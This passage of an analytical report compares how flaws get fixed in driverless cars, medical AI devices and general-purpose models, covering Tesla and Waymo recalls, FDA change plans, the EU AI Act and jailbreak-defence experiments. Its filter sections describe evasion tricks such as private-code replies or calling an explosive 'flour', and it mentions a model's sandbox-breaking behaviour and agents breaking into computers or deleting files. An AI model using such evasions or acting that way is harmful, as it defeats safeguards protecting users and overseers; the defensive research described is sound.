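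Car companies can send out a fix without NHTSA's approval, whereas medical device makers need advance approval for some changes. Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025 and filed the recall on 10 December. Between those dates, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had developed a fix and planned to file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Although the cars had already been updated, the filing committed Waymo to a written account of the defect and the remedy. NHTSA could later compare that account with what the cars did, in a follow-up investigation it calls a recall query.

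### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver has to watch the road throughout. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarises the agency's analysis of 956 reported crashes. Investigators set aside 489 of them, for example because Autopilot was off or another driver was at fault. The other 467 included at least 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died.

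NHTSA's main complaint was about supervision. Autopilot did enough of the driving for people to trust it, but its checks on whether they were paying attention were too weak. On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot, about 2.03 million of them. The remedy had five parts:

- Drivers could choose to turn on Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With this setting, a driver who accidentally overrides the steering also cancels the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably. Otherwise the car may hold its speed while nobody is steering.
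- Away from highways, the system became stricter about attention near traffic lights and stop signs.
- It monitored drivers more closely just after they turned Autopilot on.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week.
- On two models, the warnings became larger and moved higher on the screen.

These measures are mostly a retrofit, although they were delivered as software. They add checks on the driver and leave the car's ability to detect its surroundings and steer largely unchanged.

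### Crashes after the remedy

On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query. It had found 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy, and they fell into the same three groups as before:

| Type of crash | Original investigation | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Hit something in the car's path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
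| Driver accidentally turned off Autosteer | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

The proportions of the three crash types are almost identical in the two columns. If the remedy had worked much better on one type than on the others, that type should have become rarer relative to them, but 20 crashes are too few to rule out such a difference. A remedy that halved all three types would also leave the proportions unchanged. The totals don't show whether the remedy reduced crashes overall, because the two columns cover different periods and distances.

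NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) asked Tesla for data that could show whether the Autopilot recall remedy worked, including weekly mileage with Autopilot on in cars with and without the remedy. The agency also asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each part of the remedy would prevent. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2024) that he found it hard to believe there was much analysis showing the measures would improve safety.

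NHTSA had other reasons to doubt the remedy. When its testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when warnings began before and after it. The one-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could switch it on or off while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring after releasing it. A company can weaken or strengthen a software remedy at any time, which would be hard with a replaced brake part, so a regulator has to know which version each car is running.

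Tesla had also released updates outside the recall to reduce crashes on wet roads and in high-speed turn lanes. These may have reduced those crashes more than the official remedy did. But if crashes fell afterwards, it would be harder to tell which change was responsible.

Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* reports that the agency could seek further remedies or make Tesla limit where Autopilot works. NHTSA doesn't appear to have announced a result more than two and a half years after opening its query into the fix.

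NHTSA is also investigating Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Tesla system that still needs an attentive driver. In March 2026 it escalated an inquiry into nine crashes in fog, glare and other poor visibility. The inquiry could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars. Tesla told regulators that newer software would have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026).

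### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes judged that a Waymo car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out. This was a regression, because the feature had not caused the problem before the prediction method changed.

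On 22 September, Waymo noticed the first case it later linked to the defect. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a similar incident in Atlanta. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and on 30 October the company decided to send out a patch without waiting for its next regular release. The patch reached all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the defect, the last from 14 November, and no collisions.

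Waymo cars kept illegally passing school buses in Austin, Texas, after the company reported on 5 November that updates were in place. On 20 November, the lawyer for the school district, which has cameras on all its buses, wrote that five violations had occurred since that report, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of those cars may not yet have had the patch, but that can't explain the violation on 1 December, when the bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, as police told FOX Business in *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025). FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four more violations, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. Another incident followed on 14 January.

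Austin had counted 19 violations by 20 November, after about 13 weeks of school, or roughly 1.5 a week. Six more incidents followed the patch over about eight weeks. Around three of those weeks were probably holidays, so the rate was still a little over one per school week. This is a modest improvement at best, and the numbers are too small to confirm it. Waymo said its performance had improved materially.

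### More than one cause

The patch may have completely fixed the defect that Waymo reported, but Waymo linked only 12 citations to that defect, so at least seven of Austin's first 19 violations have some other explanation. Waymo didn't deploy the faulty software widely until mid-September, but Austin's violations began in the first week of classes in August, and *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's count began in May.

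The violation on 12 January had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car stopped correctly and sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Better traffic prediction would not have prevented this, but Waymo might have prevented it by retraining the remote staff or by programming the car to stay stopped whenever it detected a stop arm, whatever a person told it.

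A company can repair the cause it found and still have cars passing stopped school buses. Waymo's recall report defined the flaw by its cause, while the school district cared whether the cars kept passing buses. Engineers need a cause they can repair, but only tracking the outcome shows whether children are safer. An AI developer that blocks one jailbreak must likewise decide whether to close the report or keep it open until the model stops giving the dangerous answers.

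On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the incidents it had identified came after the recall patch. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If so, whatever Waymo changed after January probably helped more than the patch.

Most incidents can come after a software fix even if the fix made them less frequent. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the two months before a fix and 15 in the year after it. Then 60% of the incidents came after the fix, but the monthly rate fell by 75%, from 5 to 1.25. NHTSA hasn't published its total count, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't calculate Waymo's rate.

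Waymo's claim about citations has a similar weakness. A citation requires a camera or a police officer, and few school buses run in the summer. Waymo's own records of its cars' encounters with school buses would be better evidence.

### Evidence that a driving system has been fixed

The most useful figure would be the number of violations per school-bus encounter, before and after the update. Waymo says its cars have thousands of these encounters a week. Suppose there are 4,000, and the old software fails in 1 of every 2,000, or twice a week. If four weeks pass without a failure after the update, it almost certainly helped, because the chance of seeing no failures in that time without any improvement is about 1 in 3,000.

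Showing that the problem has nearly disappeared takes much longer. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, Waymo would need about 300,000 encounters without a failure, which would take 75 weeks. It would probably release new software many times in that period, and any release could cause another regression, so evidence from old versions counts for less with each release. Waymo could partly compensate by running every new version through recordings of earlier encounters, though a recording can't show how other drivers would have responded if the car had behaved differently.

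Small tests on closed ground provide little evidence that a fix works. In December, Austin's school district provided a car park and seven buses, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed. If the cars had made 100 test passes at a failure rate of 1 in 2,000, they would have had a 95% chance of showing no failures. Waymo described the session as collecting data on light patterns, which is a more realistic use for it.

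Comparisons with human drivers also depend on the measure. Austin police issued more than 7,000 tickets to drivers for passing buses that school year, and about 98% of ticketed drivers didn't get a second one in the first semester. Waymo received 24. A fleet meets far more buses than one person does, so these counts are weak evidence of which is safer per encounter. On 12 January, five other vehicles also passed the bus. The repeated tickets are better evidence about Waymo's software corrections, since one correction should reach every car and the violations continued anyway.

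### Tesla's older computers

Between 2019 and 2023, Tesla sold between 3 and 4 million cars with a computer called Hardware 3 and told buyers that the computer was capable of full self-driving. Its successor, Hardware 4, has twice the memory and moves data in and out of it about eight times as fast. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has since said that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability" for unsupervised driving, Stumpf reports in *Some Owners Say Tesla's New FSD Update Is Causing Their Cars' Computers To Overheat*.

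In the summer of 2026, Tesla released V14 Lite, a smaller version of its latest driving software, for cars with the older computer. Some owners reported that their computers then reached 102°C. Tesla's system shuts FSD off above 90°C, and a few owners said they needed a new computer. These are anecdotes, and other owners had no trouble, so the new software may not be responsible. Either way, Tesla has to test each safety improvement on both versions, and some improvements may not fit on the older computer at all.

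In April, Musk promised people who had bought FSD outright either new hardware or a discount when trading in their car. He planned "micro-factories" in major cities to install the new hardware. None existed by August, according to Phonandroid's *Sa Tesla n'était pas compatible avec la conduite autonome* (2026).

That month a Polish developer, Michał Gapiński, fitted a Hardware 4 computer from a scrapped Model Y into his 2022 Model 3. Stumpf's *One Owner Just Did What Tesla Couldn't* reports that Gapiński kept the existing camera wiring and used adapters for the new cameras. The car could drive but still showed some error codes. His work suggests that the swap is technically possible, but Tesla would need a safe, repeatable version that didn't rely on epoxy and cable ties.

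Analysts cited in Sina Auto's *HW3老车主体验满血FSD有戏了* (2026) estimated that a paid conversion might cost an owner $3,000 to $5,000. At that price, converting 4 million cars would cost $12 billion to $20 billion. Tesla's promise covers fewer than 4 million cars, since many owners never bought FSD or only subscribe to it.

Tesla has given no timetable for the upgrades. On its October earnings call, it skipped a popular shareholder question about them while promising unsupervised driving in customers' cars next year, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026). In December, Musk blamed a chip fault for the computer's limits, as Schilling (2026) reported in *Chipfehler*.

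NHTSA hasn't ordered Tesla to replace these computers. A missing feature isn't in itself a safety defect, so the duty to provide a free remedy doesn't apply. That could change if regulators found a dangerous flaw in the older cars that only a larger AI model could fix. Tesla would then have to replace the hardware, restrict what the software does or remove the feature. Restricting the software would be quickest and cheapest for Tesla, but owners would lose more of what they had paid for.

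### How quickly each remedy reaches the fleet

| Remedy | Vehicles | Time to reach them |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's school-bus patch | 3,067 | 12 days |
| Tesla's Autopilot recall | 2.03 million | Sent wirelessly from December 2023, but each owner has to turn on one part |
| Replacing Hardware 3 | Up to 4 million | No official programme yet |

Waymo's rollout was quick partly because the company owns its cars and can update them itself. Tesla relies on owners to install updates and to find the one-pull setting in a menu. Replacing hardware also requires parts, technicians and an appointment. If Tesla opened 50 micro-factories and each converted 40 cars a day for 300 days a year, converting 4 million cars would take almost seven years.

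Even for Waymo, sending the software was a small part of the delay. The company took 38 days after the first known incident to decide to release a patch, 6 more to begin the rollout and 12 to complete it. The Autopilot recall came 18 months after NHTSA escalated its investigation. Faster downloads would have barely shortened either delay, so a company that wants quicker repairs should probably invest first in finding and diagnosing flaws.

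While a company develops a permanent fix, it can restrict where or when its driverless cars drive. Waymo did this in 2026 after finding that its cars might enter flooded roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that every affected car already had an interim remedy when Waymo filed the report in May, and that Waymo had limited where the cars operated while it worked on a final one. In November, Waymo stopped using American freeways after California barred its cars from freeways over incidents in construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

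Waymo refused a similar restriction in Austin, where the school district had asked it to stop driving for about eight hours each school day until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo says its cars have far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do, so a pause might have increased some risks if people had taken ordinary taxis instead. But the company could have avoided streets with bus stops at pick-up times and kept most of its service running. The case for doing so was strong after the violation on 1 December, when Waymo knew that its patch had not been enough.

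## Medical devices and the EU AI Act: when a fix needs fresh approval

Waymo patched its cars before it filed the recall, but medical device makers often need approval first. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally has to authorise any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness before the company ships it. Important safety fixes are especially likely to need this authorisation because they affect safety significantly. According to Carvalho (2025), approval can take more than a year for some AI devices. The European Union is introducing a comparable rule for AI systems it classes as high-risk.

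### How a review changes the order of work

Suppose retraining a device's model would remove 10 units of harm a week and take four weeks of work. The retraining has a ratio of 2.5 under Smith's rule. If the company must also spend four weeks preparing a submission, the ratio falls to 1.25, and the retraining moves behind another flaw's fix that has a ratio of 2.

The regulator then takes, say, 20 weeks to read the submission. This wait adds 200 units of harm, but it doesn't change the best order, because the team can repair other flaws in the meantime. The wait does make an interim mitigation much more valuable. Suppose the team could add an on-screen warning in one week, without a review, and the warning would remove 6 of the 10 units of weekly harm. If the retrained model needs no review, adding the warning first cuts the flaw's total harm from 40 units to 26. If the model does need a review,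 the warning cuts the total from 280 units to 122.

A company can also put several fixes into one submission. This saves paperwork, but the fixes that are ready have to wait for the slowest one.

### The FDA's change control plans

A company applying to the FDA to sell a device can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes changes it expects to make later. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without another submission. The FDA proposed this approach in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

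FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and how the device should perform afterwards. It also covers how often the company expects to make changes and whether software will install them automatically. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes.
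- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The company sets the pass mark for each test in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination.

The current edition, FDA (2025), keeps these three parts.

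The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version, so that small losses cannot add up undetected. If a company compared each version only with the one before it and allowed a loss of 2 percentage points each time, five updates could lose 10 points without failing a test.

If a new version fails its tests and the company can't resolve the failure, the company should record the failure and leave the change out. The company may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. A company that doesn't follow its plan generally can't sell the changed device legally, and the FDA can seize products or ask a court to stop the sales.

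### Changes inside and outside a plan

The FDA illustrates the boundary with invented devices. These are four of them:

| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Predicting a crisis before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Running on more phones with good enough cameras | Using heat-sensing cameras, or selling a version to patients |
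| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Feeding-tube checker | Detecting misplaced tubes more reliably | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

The monitor's plan lets the company reduce false alarms if the monitor still catches almost as many real emergencies. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original catches 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of up to 2 percentage points. The company could release a retrained version that catches 89.5% and raises a third fewer false alarms, as long as the test is large enough to show that the true loss is under 2 points. A version that catches 86% and raises three quarters fewer false alarms might be better for patients, since nurses who hear fewer false alarms may respond faster to real ones, but it exceeds the allowed loss,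 so the company would have to make that case in a new submission.

In the ventilator example, the company makes exactly the change it planned but can't test it against the planned reference standard, the method for determining the right answer. It needs a new submission because the FDA authorised the test along with the change.

A plan is least useful for a flaw that nobody foresaw. A company can partly address this by planning for a result instead of a particular fault. For example, a plan to retrain the system to reduce false alarms covers false alarms from any cause, including causes the company discovers years later. But the FDA wants changes specific enough to test, and it expects most changes to a device's intended use to need a separate review.

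### An update to a lung-disease detector

Fibresolve is software that reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its maker, IMVARIA, developed a second version under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), who include IMVARIA staff, describe the update in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*.

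Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, then combines the two models' results. When the lung capacity measurement is missing, the system falls back to version 1.

The plan specified in advance that version 2 could not be more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1, either at identifying patients with IPF or at ruling it out in the others. The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients.

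| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with IPF whom it identified, out of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Other patients whom it correctly ruled out, out of 217 | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed easily, because even the bottom of each range is far above −10. But the ranges include zero, so the test doesn't show that version 2 is better. The margin was so wide that a version that identified three fewer patients with IPF, instead of three more, would probably have passed too. This kind of test works well for stopping a serious regression, but a company that wants to show it has repaired a flaw needs a second test aimed at that flaw.

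Even after the update, the system identified only 11.8% of IPF patients whose lung capacity was still good, the same share as before. These patients often have milder or earlier disease.

### How many devices have a plan

Few companies have used the option so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 43 (5.4%) had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers call this a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers have not been identified.

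Some companies may not intend to change their devices. Others may worry that a plan will delay the first approval, since the FDA has to be satisfied with every change in it. If problems with a plan remain unresolved, the FDA may authorise the device once the company withdraws the plan, which is tempting for a company that wants to start selling. Changing a plan later also usually requires a new submission.

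Use of these plans does seem to be growing. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of FDA data up to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. The public summaries showed that a company might retrain its device, but they didn't cover continuous monitoring or give the drop in performance that would prompt retraining. These studies also count plans rather than the repairs companies have made under them.

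Chatbots and other generative systems may not fit this approach well. The FDA asked for public comment on them between August and October 2026. According to *AI Medical Devices Keep Changing After Clearance* (Goryachev, 2026), the agency is concerned that change plans assume a model's behaviour is fixed at clearance. That seems slightly overstated, because the FDA's guidance also considers devices that keep learning automatically. Setting a pass mark may be the harder problem. A lung detector is right or wrong about each patient, but the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers to people in distress often disagreed with one another.

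### Corrective action and modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts some of its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems, who are usually the companies that develop them. High-risk systems include AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for certain listed uses, such as recruitment.

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and tell the authorities.

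Article 43(4) can delay the correction. It requires a new conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A provider could therefore have a duty to act immediately but be unable to release the repair yet. Disabling the faulty feature would satisfy that duty while the provider completes the assessment, but users would lose the feature until then.

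As in the United States, providers can plan ahead. If a provider of a system that keeps learning describes future changes in its first assessment and technical documents, those changes don't count as substantial modifications. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be, and that EU medical-device law has no direct equivalent. It calls the FDA's plan the most developed model outside the EU. A company that sells in both markets will probably start from its American plan, without knowing whether a European assessor will accept it.

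None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments take effect |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to specify where existing product law can replace some of the Act's duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for the listed uses, such as recruitment |
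| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The amendments also added a narrower duty to repair safeguards. They ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. If a general image generator could foreseeably produce such material, its provider must have reasonable safeguards and correct misuse that people report, including ways around the safeguards. Filters, refusal training and usage restrictions can all count, so the provider can choose between a retrofit and an update. Which safeguards are reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system, since a provider can't recall an open-source model. This duty overrides any ranking by cost, so a provider should handle the flaws it covers outside the ordinary queue.

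### The exemption for older systems

High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt as long as their design stays the same. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company that sells one unit of a diagnostic device in July 2028 can keep selling identical units for years without extra certification. If it significantly changes the design, it must comply with all the relevant duties. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by a deadline in 2030 even if they haven't changed.

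Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the combined delay and exemption "a loophole", according to the website Agent Liability EU. The objection is that companies save money by leaving old systems unchanged.

Suppose a company sells an older recruitment tool that wrongly rejects some qualified applicants. Retraining it would cost €100,000 and save €300,000 in complaints and lost customers. But if retraining counts as a significant change, it also triggers €500,000 of compliance work, and the company is better off keeping the flaw. If the Act applied to old and new systems alike, the company would have to spend the €500,000 anyway to stay on the market, so it would make the repair. The exemption for older systems discourages the repair because the company has to pay for compliance only if it makes the repair.

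It may also push companies toward weaker repairs. A company might add a small filter and hope it won't legally count as a design change, even when retraining would remove the cause. An older system never had a conformity assessment under the Act, so its provider probably can't use the exception for changes planned in that assessment.

Supporters of the exemption can answer that companies need to know which rules apply to products they have already designed and sold. If every older system had to pass an assessment by the same date, the assessors might not be able to keep up, and companies might withdraw useful systems that have no known flaw. This is a good argument for giving older systems more time, but a weaker one for an exemption with no end date.

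A second reply is that companies must correct known risks anyway. This is convincing for medical devices, because EU device law separately requires companies to correct unsafe products. It is less convincing for recruitment software, because the exemption lifts the Act's high-risk duties, apparently including Article 20, and no comparable product-safety law covers recruitment tools. Discrimination and data-protection law still apply, but they don't cover every kind of bad decision.

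The exemption may also expire by itself for many systems. A recruitment tool built on a hosted model can't stay unchanged for long, because developers retire their models, and moving to a new one would probably be a significant change. The problem is likely to last longest for self-contained software that a private company sells for one of the listed uses and has no commercial reason to alter.

Nobody can measure the effect before the duties begin. The EU could reduce the risk by letting companies make safety repairs without losing the exemption, or by giving every older system a final deadline, as it already has for systems that public authorities use. It could also copy the Backfit Rule, under which the NRC must order a change to an old plant when adequate protection requires it.

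### When a model's safety report needs revising

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate duties under the AI Act. They can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show how they meet these duties. For the most capable models, developers write a Model Report explaining why they consider the severe risks acceptable, and they must revise it when that explanation no longer holds.

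OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company interprets this. OpenAI will reassess the risks and revise a report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting those risks "has been materially undermined". Its three examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do, new uses or integrations that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident.

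This duty therefore applies to unchanged models too, so a developer can't avoid it by leaving an old model alone. If an agent broke into another company's computers, OpenAI might have to revise its report even if it hadn't changed the model. Revising a report is also much less of an obstacle than an FDA submission, because the framework describes reassessment and reporting but no step in which OpenAI waits for a regulator to approve a repair.

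Many flaws that users notice fall outside the duty. OpenAI's definition centres on severe harm, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Ordinary flattery wouldn't qualify, nor would an agent deleting one user's files.

OpenAI also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer under the Code's criteria, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. Under the first exception, a report could go without an update even if the model's safeguards have become easier to bypass, although a serious bypass should trigger a revision separately.

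The exception for an upcoming release depends on that release happening. A company that cancelled the new model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, would have to go back and check the report it had skipped. Even when the new model ships on time, the old one may stay in use for months, as GPT-4o did, and its users would still rely on the old report.

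## Experiments on filters, patches and retraining

Companies usually change several things at once when they repair a live product, so it is hard to tell how much each change helped. In an experiment, researchers can apply one fix to one model and run the same tests before and after. To rank a fix, a developer needs to know how much harm it removes, whether it works on cases it wasn't trained on, how much computing it uses and what it breaks, but few studies measure all four.

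### Filters trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the method behind Anthropic's filters. Staff start from a constitution of written rules, as they did for Fable 5's biology filter. A language model uses the rules to write large numbers of example requests and answers, and the researchers vary these and add a large pool of harmless material. They then train an input classifier, which reads the user's request, and an output classifier, which reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. The output classifier defeats many common jailbreaks by itself because the dangerous answer still has to appear, however odd the request. The input classifier can catch attempts to get around the output classifier, such as a request to reply in a private code.

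In an automated test, jailbreaks worked 86% of the time on an unprotected model and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers increased the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. A service that uses 1,000 hours of processor time a day would need another 237 hours every day for as long as it kept the filter.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) presents a successor that needs less compute. The new system also judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because a classifier that reads only the answer can miss a danger that depends on the question. If a user tells the model to call an explosive "flour", for example, the answer may look like a bread recipe.

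Reading whole conversations takes more computing, so the system screens traffic in two stages, as Fable 5.1's filter does. Suppose a quick classifier uses 1 unit of computing per exchange and passes 2% of traffic to a thorough one that uses 100. The average is 1 + (0.02 × 100) = 3 units per exchange, compared with 100 if the thorough classifier read everything. But a harmful exchange now escapes if either classifier misses it. If the quick one catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the thorough one catches 98% of those it receives, together they catch only about 93%. A developer should therefore set the quick classifier to flag too much and let the thorough one clear the false alarms.

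Perez and Sharma report that the full system costs a fortieth as much as a single classifier that reads every exchange in context. If the single classifier added 40% to the cost of running the model, for example, the full system would add 1%. The full system refused 0.05% of production traffic.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system. No attack got answers to all eight of the test's dangerous questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is good evidence that the system resists universal jailbreaks, but weaker evidence that it resists narrow ones, because an attack that worked on three of the eight questions would still count as a success for the defence.

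The refusal rate also depends heavily on what a filter covers. Fable 5's much broader filters interrupted up to 5% of sessions at launch. Anthropic has since narrowed them further, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks in Fable 5.2 than in Fable 5.1. A filter on a broad subject will probably have a refusal rate above 0.05%.

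### Learning a defence from a few examples

People can only write rules about dangers they anticipate. The alternative is to accept that some new jailbreaks will get through and to block each kind soon after it appears. Peng and colleagues tested this approach in *Rapid Response* (2024). They took a few examples of a jailbreak, used a language model to generate many similar ones (which they call proliferation), and trained a defence on the enlarged set.

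Retraining a classifier that screens requests worked best. After training on one example of each kind of jailbreak, it cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240. It also worked on variants it had not been shown, though less well, cutting their success rate by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of harmless requests rose modestly.

The experiment started with examples of the jailbreak already in hand, but a real developer has to discover the jailbreak first. Suppose a jailbreak causes 10 units of harm a day, and the developer takes 20 days to discover it and 2 more to build the defence, for a total of 220 units. Halving the build time would prevent 10 units of harm, while halving the discovery time would prevent 100. *Rapid Response* lists real-time detection among the areas that need more research.

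Developers have since used similar methods on live products, as Anthropic did after Amazon's report on Fable 5 and OpenAI does with its browser agent. Neither company has published a figure comparable to the factor of 15, so it is unclear how well their defences work against attacks they don't already know about.

### Training a prefix

A learned prefix steers the model's own behaviour, which filters leave unchanged. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers ship such prefixes between major releases, as software companies ship patches.

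A language model converts each token of text into a long list of numbers before processing it. In Llama-2 7B, a small open-weight model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers. The prefix consists of 50 extra lists that don't correspond to any real words, placed in front of whatever the user types. That makes 204,800 numbers, or about 0.003% of the size of the model. Training works like this:

1. The developer picks a safer model to imitate. It needs to see only that model's answers, so the safer model can belong to another company.
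2. It sets the prefix to the numbers for an ordinary instruction, such as "Generate safe responses".
3. It collects the safer model's answers to a set of prompts. It then adjusts the prefix, and nothing else, until the original model becomes likely to write the same words.
4. It makes pairs of answers to the same prompt, a good one from the safer model and a bad one from the original. It throws out pairs in which the two are nearly as bad as each other or the "good" answer is still unsafe.
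5. It adjusts the prefix again, to make the good answer in each pair more likely compared with the bad one.

The last step uses a method called direct preference optimisation. For each pair, the computer tries to reduce

L = −log σ(β × [log(p₁(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p₁(bad) / p₀(bad))])

where p₀ is the probability that the original model gives an answer, p₁ is the probability with the prefix, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting, here 0.1. A prefix that changed nothing would have a loss of 0.693. If the prefix doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, the bracket equals log 4, or 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.626.

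Both rounds of training are necessary. After step 3 alone, the model wrote fluently but was still nearly as toxic as before, and it preferred the good answer in a pair about as often as chance would predict. When the researchers skipped step 3, toxicity fell but writing quality collapsed. The prefix also worked better in the toxicity test when it began as a written instruction, reaching a safety rate of 82%, compared with 34% when it began as random numbers.

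### How well the prefix worked

Arif and colleagues tested models for toxicity with 120 openings chosen to provoke offensive text. They counted a failure if any of a model's five continuations was toxic. They also gave each model MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

| Model | Failures, original | Failures, with prefix | Failures, safer model | Exam score, original | Exam score, with prefix |
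|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 92.5% | 18.3% | 26.7% | 45.7% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 85.8% | 23.3% | 17.5% | 66.0% | 65.9% |
| Aya-23 8B | 88.3% | 1.7% | 7.5% | 49.4% | 44.0% |

Two of the patched models did better than the models they were imitating, probably because the researchers generated 25 answers from the safer model for each prompt and used the least toxic as the good example when training the prefix. A plain written instruction to be safe left the failure rate above 80% on all three models.

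The prefix also reduced failure rates on a different collection of provocative prompts not used in training, from 84.2% to 5.8% for Llama-2 and from 80.8% to 17.5% for Llama-3.

The prefix nearly eliminated gendered words from sentences about people at work, but it had less effect on the model's underlying gender preference. On the larger of two Vicuna models, a measure of how unevenly the model rates "he" and "she" as the next word fell only from 0.45 to 0.43, while the safer model scored 0.14. The published examples also show a side effect that the scores don't measure, which is that the gender-neutral text can stop depending on the prompt. The smaller Vicuna continued a sentence about a friend who likes grey and another about a friend who likes collecting with almost exactly the same description of a sociable, creative person who enjoys travel.

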